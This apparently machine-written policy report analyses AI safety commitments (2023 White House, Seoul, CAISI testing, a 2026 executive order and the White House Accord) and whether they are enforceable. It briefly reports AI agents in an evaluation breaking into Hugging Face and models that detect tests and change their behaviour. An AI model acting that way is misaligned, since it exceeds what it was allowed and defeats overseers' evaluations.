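# Voluntary and legislated AI safety commitments: how promises become enforceable

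## What AI companies have promised and what makes a promise enforceable

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public or signed promises by AI companies to test their systems for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and misuse, and let outsiders examine them. No statute requires the promised conduct, and a company that breaks a promise faces no stated penalty. Most commitments come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Presidents Biden and Trump both relied on voluntary commitments in federal AI policy, while the European Union and several American states passed laws on some of the same matters.

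The promises concern risks that outsiders cannot easily see. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an intruder exploit them, and governments have similar worries about models with extensive knowledge of biology or chemistry. Before release, usually only the developer knows how far these abilities go. A government that wants to learn more must compel or persuade the developer to give it access, and the US federal government has so far mostly used persuasion. Whether the resulting voluntary promises can gain legal or commercial force without a new statute depends first on exactly what the companies promised.

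### The White House and Seoul commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to test the security of their systems, partly with the help of independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with one another, governments and researchers. They also promised to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, let third parties find and report vulnerabilities, develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated content, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. A second round with similar companies followed in September 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

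Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others. Anyone can look for a published account of a model's limitations, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether its internal testing was serious. The companies promised to test their models without specifying which tests they would run, a minimum duration or a result that would stop a release. The White House appointed no inspector, but it said at the time that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, so the companies had some reason to think that binding rules might follow. Four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) soon founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to work out good practice among themselves.

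On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies, some of them Chinese or from the Middle East. More organisations had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Seoul text contains a stricter promise than any in the 2023 list. According to the UK government's announcement, the companies would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". They also promised accountable governance and public transparency about how they handle frontier risks.

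The Seoul signatories' promise to stop is a major commitment, but the word "sufficiently" weakens it considerably. Engineers can honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is sufficient, and the signatories gave nobody outside the company the authority to settle the disagreement. Outsiders can score companies' published safety policies against the commitments, as some researchers have done, but a bad score doesn't oblige a company to do anything.

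### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

A testing agreement gives a government body access to a developer's model, often before release, so that officials can measure the model's dangerous capabilities. In the United States, that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. By November 2026, its acronym had changed to CAISSI.

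OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since 2024. Both later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but the centre still mainly measures what models can do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Under these agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI may evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards, do joint research with the developers, and test in classified settings. Experts from other agencies may take part.

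NIST reports that developers frequently give the government versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which they would never release publicly. The version sold to customers refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it shows how well the refusals work but reveals little about what the model could do without them. That ability matters because users find ways around refusals, and someone who steals a model can remove them.

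By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That total covers all of the centre's work to that date, so it doesn't show what the three new agreements produced or what happened after a worrying result. NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI reports its findings and the developer decides how to respond. NIST announced no penalty for a developer that withholds a model and no power for CAISI to delay a release. Tom's Hardware noted that the centre has no permanent basis in statute.

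Coverage also has a gap. Tom's Hardware wrote that all five major frontier labs now took part, counting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. That list does not include Meta, which signed both the 2023 commitments and the later White House Accord.

### The executive order of June 2026

The NSA, America's signals-intelligence agency, became involved when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a system for examining models before release.

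Officials first develop a classified benchmark for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

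The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers three days complies. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and the public may get it later. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the previous version of the order had allowed 90 days. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that excels at biology but is mediocre at breaking into computers would not meet the definition.

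Everything the developer does under this arrangement is optional. Trump specified in section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and Congress can still pass a licensing law. Under section 5(c), a clause that presidents routinely add to executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or "any other person". A hospital attacked by a model whose developer skipped the 30 days therefore has no claim under the order.

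Section 4 of the order is different because it rests on existing criminal statutes. In it, the president told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. The section concerns intrusion, so a developer commits no offence under it by declining a test.

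The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet them, and the public cannot comment on them as it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but developers have no right to see them. The secrecy also hinders enforcement, since customers, insurers and courts cannot hold a company to a threshold they cannot read, though the firm does not discuss this problem.

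### The White House Accord and its deadlines

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Crowell & Moring, recent breaches involving AI agents have raised concern about AI safety and helped prompt a wave of state lawmaking.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump published on his social network the same day. "Super intelligence" here is simply the president's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording,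 which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment. The listed areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
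3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors, and ensures that the company remedies what they find.

The third layer has no counterpart in the 2023 list, where independent experts helped with testing but nobody audited the company's controls as a whole. Its strength depends on details the page doesn't specify. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company picks its own auditor. The signatories are also to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies will have a major role in setting the standards they are audited against.

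The signatories were careful about legal force, writing that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring read this as stopping short of support for legislation now. The signatories' firmest statement is that, whether or not anyone requires these controls, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Crowell & Moring report that Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing".

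The page carried no dates. The White House gave them in a statement on 3 December 2026, the day officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies (CNA, 2026, quotes the statement). (The statement lists SpaceX where the September reports list xAI.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", and the companies are to announce a process for putting internal controls into practice. By 31 January 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place, and an independent committee of each board is to meet to review the company's compliance with the Accord.

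The statement's wording is firmer for some measures than for others. The companies "agreed" to the auditor and "committed" to the minimum standards, but they only "will aim to" hold the committee meeting. A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing or publishing an audit. The January deadline is for setting standards for the companies' controls and does not require the controls to work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor have not yet been defined. It also reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, which four developers founded in 2023, though the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, does not mention this.

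Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That is fair in one respect, because the deadlines make a breach easier to spot, but they do not increase the penalty for one. In October a company could say that it was working towards an external audit, and nobody could contradict it. From 1 January 2027 a journalist, a senator or a customer can ask for the auditor's name. In early December none of the deadlines had passed, so there was no record yet of who had met them.

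### Who may complain, before whom, and for what remedy

Lawyers and regulators use "enforceable" in several senses. A practical test is to ask who may complain when a company breaks a promise, to whom, and what remedy they can get.

An ordinary contract shows how the answers fit together. Suppose a hospital buys diagnostic software, and the seller promises in the contract to test every update before installing it, then skips a test. The hospital is entitled to complain because it is a party to the contract, it can go to a court that has authority over the seller, and it can ask for damages or end the contract. The promise is much weaker if any one of these is missing. A patients' group that knows about the skipped test may be unable to sue on the contract because it is not a party to it. Without a court or arbitrator to hear its case, the hospital could complain to the seller but could not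 force it to respond. And if the contract limits damages to the price of one month's service, the seller may decide that paying them is cheaper than testing.

The table puts the AI instruments to the same test. It covers only what the instruments themselves provide.

| Instrument | Who can look inside the company | Who may complain, and before whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Independent experts who help with testing | Nobody named | None |
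| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody named; the public can read company policies | Nobody named | None |
| Testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | CAISI and experts from other agencies | CAISI can raise findings with the developer | None announced; the developer may improve the product |
| Executive order, June 2026 | The government, if the developer opts in | Nobody; section 5(c) rules out claims under the order | None |
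| The Accord, September 2026 | An internal team and an external auditor that the company engages | The team and the auditor report to a committee of the company's own board | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |

Only the Accord has an entry in every column. An auditor can complain, a committee can hear the complaint, and the remedy is repair. But all of this happens inside the company. The committee's members are directors of the same company whose product launch they might have to delay, and neither the September text nor the December statement requires them to tell the government or the public what the auditor found. This kind of internal oversight can work well when directors fear something worse from outside, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer, but the Accord creates no such threat.

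Outsiders may still have a claim, even though the instruments themselves do not give them one. A regulator that polices misleading statements, for instance, does not need the signatories' permission to compare a company's public promise with its conduct. Crowell & Moring list private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those investigating alleged AI harms more vigorously. These parties might complain, but whether existing law gives them a hearing and a remedy for a broken safety promise is a separate question.

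### The compliance condition

Even an enforceable promise binds only if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Let *c* be what the company spends or forgoes by keeping the promise, *p* the chance that someone catches the company if it breaks the promise, and *L* the loss that the company suffers if caught. Keeping the promise costs *c* for certain. Breaking it costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, which is an expected cost of *p* × *L*. A company that cares only about expected cost therefore gains by keeping the promise when

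*c* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose a developer has promised an outside audit before each major release. In this example, which uses invented figures, the auditor's fee and the sales lost during the audit total $20 million. If the developer skips the audit, it has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, in which case it loses $100 million in cancelled contracts and legal costs. The expected cost of breaking the promise is $10 million, half the cost of keeping it, so the developer skips the audit.

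| Case (invented numbers) | *c* | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20m | 10% | $100m | $10m | Break the promise |
| Better detection | $20m | 30% | $100m | $30m | Keep it |
| Larger loss | $20m | 10% | $300m | $30m | Keep it |
| Near-certain detection, trivial loss | $20m | 90% | $5m | $4.5m | Break the promise |

Tripling the chance of detection has the same effect as tripling the loss, and either is enough to change the developer's choice. With a loss of $100 million, the break-even point is a 20 per cent chance of detection; with a 10 per cent chance, it is a loss of $200 million. The last row roughly describes a testing agreement that lets officials see almost everything but gives them no power to act on what they find. If the possible loss is smaller than the cost of compliance, not complying is cheaper even when detection is certain.

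A developer is caught only if somebody notices the breach and somebody with standing acts on it. Suppose the 10 per cent in the starting case is a 50 per cent chance that someone notices, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that anyone who notices then acts. An external auditor might raise the first figure to 90 per cent. If the second stays at 20 per cent, *p* rises only to 18 per cent and the expected cost of a breach to $18 million, so the developer still skips the audit. Rules on who may complain, and to whom, mainly affect the second figure, while the remedy determines much of *L*.

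Vague wording also lowers *p*. To show that a company broke the Seoul promise, a complainant has to prove that the remaining risks were not "sufficiently mitigated", whereas showing that a company missed the first date under the Accord only requires proof that it had no external auditor on 31 December.

The cost *c* can also change. It usually includes business that a careful company loses to a careless one. If $12 million of the $20 million is sales lost to rivals that release without an audit, then *c* falls to $8 million when every rival also waits for its auditor. Keeping the promise is then cheaper than breaking it, even at the original odds. This is the economic case for signing such promises together. However, Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination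 to "pace" AI development.

The condition simplifies by treating the company as a single decision-maker that knows *p* and *L*. In practice executives guess at both, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may weigh them differently from the shareholders. Some companies would test thoroughly even if nobody were watching, because testing finds faults that would embarrass them later; for them *c* is small or even negative. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, which limits *L* even when an accident does more damage than that. The formula is useful for separating proposals that help outsiders find out about a breach from proposals that increase the company's loss from one. Most of the instruments since 2023 belong to the first group.

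### How a promise hardens

A voluntary practice hardens when someone gains the power to penalize companies for not following it. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects this to happen to the June order. It writes that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend "to harden into de facto standards of care", and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure as their peers join. Its example is a Californian scheme for certifying companies that sell AI to the state, which the firm concedes is limited to those vendors. This is weak evidence of a general tendency, and law firms have a professional interest in telling clients to prepare early. But the mechanism is plausible, and it takes several distinct forms, which are easiest to follow with a single promise, such as the Accord's external audit.

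The phrase from Ropes & Gray combines two ideas. A de facto standard is a practice that firms must follow to do business although no law requires it. If every large customer refused to buy from an unaudited developer, the audit would be a de facto standard, and a developer that skipped it would lose sales. The standard of care is the conduct that a court expects of a reasonable firm when deciding whether a firm was negligent. If most developers hire auditors, an injured person's lawyer can argue that a reasonable developer would have hired one, and if the claim succeeds, the developer pays damages. A legislature can also reward firms that follow a named standard by giving them a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from liability.

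Insurers could also penalize a developer that skips an audit. In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions, so it could charge an unaudited developer more or refuse to cover it. It could also write an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy, so that the developer would have to pay for an AI-caused break-in itself. In the compliance condition, the higher premium is a cost the developer is certain to bear if it skips the audit, while the exclusion increases *L*.

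Companies and government agencies can use a supplier questionnaire, a list of safety and security questions that a supplier must answer before or during a contract. One question might be whether an external auditor has examined the supplier's controls in the past year. Once the answer goes into the contract, it can become a representation, a statement of fact that gives the other side a remedy if it is false. A customer could then sue the same developer over a false answer, even though the developer owed nobody anything under the Accord. The buyer can also add a flow-down clause, which obliges the supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. The audit can then reach a developer that never signed the Accord and has never dealt with the buyer directly.

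## Three views on whether voluntary commitments are enough

The Accord carries no legal penalty, and people disagree about whether it needs one. Trump administration officials and some free-market analysts think that self-policing backed by existing law works better than a new statute would. Some lawyers and people building a market in AI insurance expect customers, courts and insurers to penalize developers who break their commitments. Others want legislation because they doubt that anything else will make developers keep their commitments once doing so becomes expensive. OpenAI, which signed the Accord, has also called for mandatory rules.

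### Self-policing under existing law

When Trump presented the Accord, he said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He called the document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Both men expressed confidence in the companies, but in these remarks neither explained why a statute would do worse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, has explained at length why he thinks it would.

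Much of Ferguson's argument is about speed. He told lawmakers about heavy-handed regulators that "by the time they even figure out what's going on, it will have changed", according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. If Congress required every developer to run a particular test of hacking ability before release, and all new models scored full marks a year later, officials could no longer use the test to identify the most dangerous models. Developers would still have to run it until Congress amended the law, whereas companies testing under a voluntary commitment could switch to a harder test within weeks. Congress could partly avoid this problem by writing a general duty and letting an agency update the tests. But Ferguson was talking about regulators, so he would presumably expect the agency to fall behind too.

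Ferguson also thinks that regulation protects large companies from small ones. In a January 2025 statement on an FTC staff report about AI partnerships, he repeated his earlier warning that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" would squelch innovation, "further entrench Big Tech incumbents" and drive innovators abroad. A fixed compliance cost, for example, takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year (an invented figure), a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. Ferguson later told senators that a Biden-era rulemaking on AI and algorithmic pricing would have imposed "staggering" compliance costs, and he called the EU's AI Act "a recipe for killing innovation", according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026).

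This explains his reaction when AI companies began asking for safety rules in September 2026. Ferguson doubted their sincerity because they were also seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development, as Koenig (2026) reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Large firms that want both rules for everyone and permission to coordinate do look rather like a cartel. But the Accord is open to a similar suspicion, because its signatories are all large companies that plan to write standards smaller developers may later have to follow.

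Supporters of self-policing still expect the law to deal with harm. On 25 September Ferguson said the United States should use its existing legal tools, and suggested that developers who instruct an AI agent would be liable for the harm it does. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that he also thought the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could apply to AI developers.

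Ferguson wants the FTC to use its powers narrowly, though. In August he said that the agency now goes after AI companies whose marketing promises more than their products deliver, and no longer targets a product for having a "potentially illegal" use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He argued for a similar limit in 2024, when he dissented from the FTC's decision to penalise Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury that its victims could not avoid, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC*.

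Under this approach, a developer is liable for false claims and actual injuries, and officials don't have to predict which capabilities will turn out to be dangerous. It suits harms that are frequent, visible and small enough for the developer to pay for. It is much less suited to a rare disaster, because the developer would be held liable only afterwards, when it might be unable to pay.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the Accord more qualified support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) describes the Accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI and "in many ways a positive step". His title refers to the heading of the Accord's text, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". But he writes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. People who favour self-regulation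 have good reason to press such questions, since a visible failure of the Accord would strengthen the case for the statute they hope to avoid.

### Customers, courts and insurers as enforcers

Ropes & Gray sums up its prediction about the June 2026 executive order as "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow". A voluntary framework can become a standard of care only after many companies join it, and the firm describes several reasons they might. Participants in the order's cybersecurity clearinghouse could get valuable intelligence about software vulnerabilities. The "trusted partners" arrangement might create a tiered system in which some companies receive the most capable models early. A bank or electricity company that wanted early access would then have a reason to prefer developers that took part. Companies might also stay out, because a developer's trade secrets could leak during the government's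 review, and a litigant could later subpoena vulnerability data that participants had shared.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe a more direct commercial route. A software company needs insurance to reassure large business customers, and it must adopt the insurer's required safeguards to get it. If the company ignores them, it loses the insurance and then the contract. They believe insurers will ask for the right safeguards because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, whereas governments tend to write rules that are too broad or soon out of date.

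Trout and colleagues' main recent example is protection against copyright claims, which they argue competition turned into a requirement for selling to businesses. Microsoft promised it to customers of its Copilot tools in late 2023. Within months OpenAI, Adobe and others offered similar protection, and smaller vendors bought insurance so they could make comparable promises.

They also cite older precedents, including the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers founded in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. The institute rated how well cars protected people in crashes and also lobbied for airbags. The lobbying suggests that the insurers did not expect market pressure alone to be enough.

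Copyright is a favourable case for their argument because the customer faces the lawsuit. A firm that uses a model to draft letters has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger who uses the same model to design a pathogen. Buyers mostly ask about risks to themselves, so they will press developers about harm to outsiders only if the law makes someone in the supply chain pay for it. Trout and colleagues partly accept this and write that policymakers could help by assigning liability more clearly. They also concede that insurers still lack good models of the risks from frontier AI. All three have a commercial interest in the answer. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is developing standards, audits and risk models for insurers, and Trout consults for it.

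In *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, contributors to OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also urge insurers to make good AI risk management a condition of full cover. They prefer this to excluding AI liabilities from policies, as some large insurers want to do. The model is cyber insurance, where applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their safeguards and pay less if the safeguards are strong. Insurers could take their questions from existing documents such as NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

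The contributors also describe insurers doing the opposite before the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers guaranteed complex mortgage securities that they could not properly assess, and the guarantees made those securities more attractive to investors. An insurer that covered a poorly understood AI product could mislead customers in much the same way.

Most of their argument concerns businesses that use AI. A frontier developer would face the pressure only if those businesses passed their insurer's questions on to it. The contributors also say their proposal "is not an alternative to regulation", so people can expect private demand to help enforce promises and still want a statute.

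### Legislation as the only binding force

Supporters of legislation point out that companies can revise their promises on their own, that no outside body judges the revisions, and that rivals gain by promising less. Rost's April 2026 paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, sets out all three problems. It rates six governance arrangements, including the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria from political theory. The voluntary commitments fail on four, more than any other arrangement.

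One of those criteria is accountability, which Rost divides into three parts. Outsiders must be able to observe what a company does, a competent body must be able to demand that the company justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost finds all three missing. Anthropic revised its main safety policy in May 2025, and outside observers thought the changes weakened several commitments, but nobody outside the company could require an explanation or impose a penalty.

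He expects competition to make matters worse. A developer that cuts safety work can charge less than its competitors or release sooner, which raises *c* in the compliance condition for developers that keep their promises. A statute covering every developer could remove much of that advantage if someone enforced it.

Readers can also use Rost's ratings to compare voluntary arrangements with legislated ones. He uses "corrigibility" to mean the ability of outsiders to correct or stop an AI system.

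| Arrangement | Basis | Accountability | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Federal statute | Strong | Strong |
| EU AI Act | EU legislation | Strained | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision; developers cooperate voluntarily | Adequate | Failing |
| Frontier developers' commitments | Companies' own promises | Failing | Strained |

Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration highly because it can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. The British institute publishes its evaluations and answers questions from Parliament, but it cannot make a developer change a model or delay a release. Rost rates the institute above the EU's AI Act on accountability, partly because only three of the 27 member states had designated both required national authorities by early 2025. His ratings suggest that a statute can give officials powers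 that developers will not grant voluntarily, but that those powers achieve little until a government pays people to use them.

Rost thinks mandatory testing is necessary, but that even a well-enforced testing law would not be enough if models can hide abilities from their examiners. He cites evidence that some recent models detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

Rost made the ratings alone, using a framework he designed himself, as he acknowledges. He also notes that it is impossible to tell from six cases whether voluntary commitments score badly because the institutions are weak or because the models are so capable. He wrote before the Accord, whose external auditors might improve the first part of accountability because more people would see what a developer does. However, those auditors would report to a committee of the developer's own board.

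On 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) also promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted. He wrote that the possibility that AI will speed up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (quoted in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The company wants testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and compulsory incident reports for the most advanced systems.

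NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. The shift had already begun in June, when OpenAI proposed a federal framework and a stronger CAISI in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's president signed the Accord three weeks after Lehane's post, so the company evidently sees no contradiction between making voluntary promises and asking for a law.

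Critics close to the White House say that the companies are lobbying for rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, NDTV reports. OpenAI responds that the rules should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and should not restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. That would spare most start-ups, though a small company that reached the frontier would still face the full cost. OpenAI's self-interest doesn't settle whether it is right. A developer might ask for such a law to keep newcomers out, or for the legitimate reason that it plans to spend heavily on safety and wants its rivals bound by the same rules.

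Other supporters of legislation trust the companies less than Lehane does. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets developers define the scope of their own oversight. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, extends the criticism to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to embed independent evaluators in AI companies and set safety standards through a new industry organisation. She asks who would select the evaluators and suspects the plan may be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation.

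Some people want to keep self-regulation and add government backing. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the Accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. According to Basu, Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about predictions of how companies, courts, insurers and governments will behave. Evidence from AI and older industries can test five of these predictions.

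1. Does concern for reputation keep companies to their promises? Trump's "morally binding" pact depends on it, while Rost expects competition to wear the promises down. The most informative cases are those in which keeping a promise would have delayed a product or given sales to a rival.

2. Will courts and regulators enforce public promises? Ferguson relies on existing law to punish false claims and actual harm, and Ropes & Gray expect common practice to become a standard of care. Both need someone to bring a case and win it. A promise that is too vague to break would defeat them, as would a judge who found that the injured person had no right to sue over it.

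3. Do insurers and buyers in fact ask for test results? Trout and colleagues and the OECD.AI contributors mostly describe what insurers could or should do. Real application forms and contracts would show whether anyone asks about the model itself, and whether a bad answer changes the price or loses the sale.

4. Do promises lead to law or displace it? The Accord leaves room for later legislation, while Ramos suspects that industry-run oversight serves to forestall it. Legislators can copy a working practice into a bill, or they can cite the same practice as a reason to wait.

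5. Do promises survive a change of government? In January 2025 an executive order revoked federal AI safety requirements from the previous administration, as Rost notes. A statute is harder to remove because repeal needs a vote of Congress. Private contracts and insurance policies don't need a president's support to stay in force, but a company that made a promise to please one administration may have little reason to keep it under the next.

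## Whether companies keep promises backed only by reputation

Reputation can enforce a promise only if someone outside the company notices a breach and can attribute it to that company and to something it promised. People whose opinion matters to the company, such as customers, staff, investors or officials, must then react in ways that harm it. In the compliance condition, noticing and attributing a breach raise *p*, while the reaction determines most of *L*.

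Outsiders would never notice many breaches, because the promised conduct takes place inside the company. OpenAI has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and vulnerabilities, as they had agreed to do. It didn't name those members or describe the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell which companies kept their word.

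Outsiders cannot attribute a broken promise to a company that can plausibly deny having made it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Critics said that OpenAI's own safety framework required safeguards against misalignment for models with this classification. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that two outside analysts found no ambiguity in the text. Nobody had the authority to settle the matter before the release.

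Even a clear breach may do a company little harm. A customer who wants a good coding assistant loses nothing when the developer publishes its biosecurity tests a month late, and an investor may prefer the earlier launch. Staff and officials probably have more influence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators.

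Companies sometimes act against their own financial interests. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. That case concerned limits on how a customer may use a model. It is harder to observe whether companies keep promises about testing and delay, and most of the evidence on those promises is less encouraging.

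### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They searched for evidence in documents that each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it met the indicator, and no point if the documents fell short or the search found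 none. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The average across all 16 companies was 53.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

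| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing the origin of AI content | 92% |
| Public reporting on capabilities and safety | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 35% |
| Helping to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
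| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

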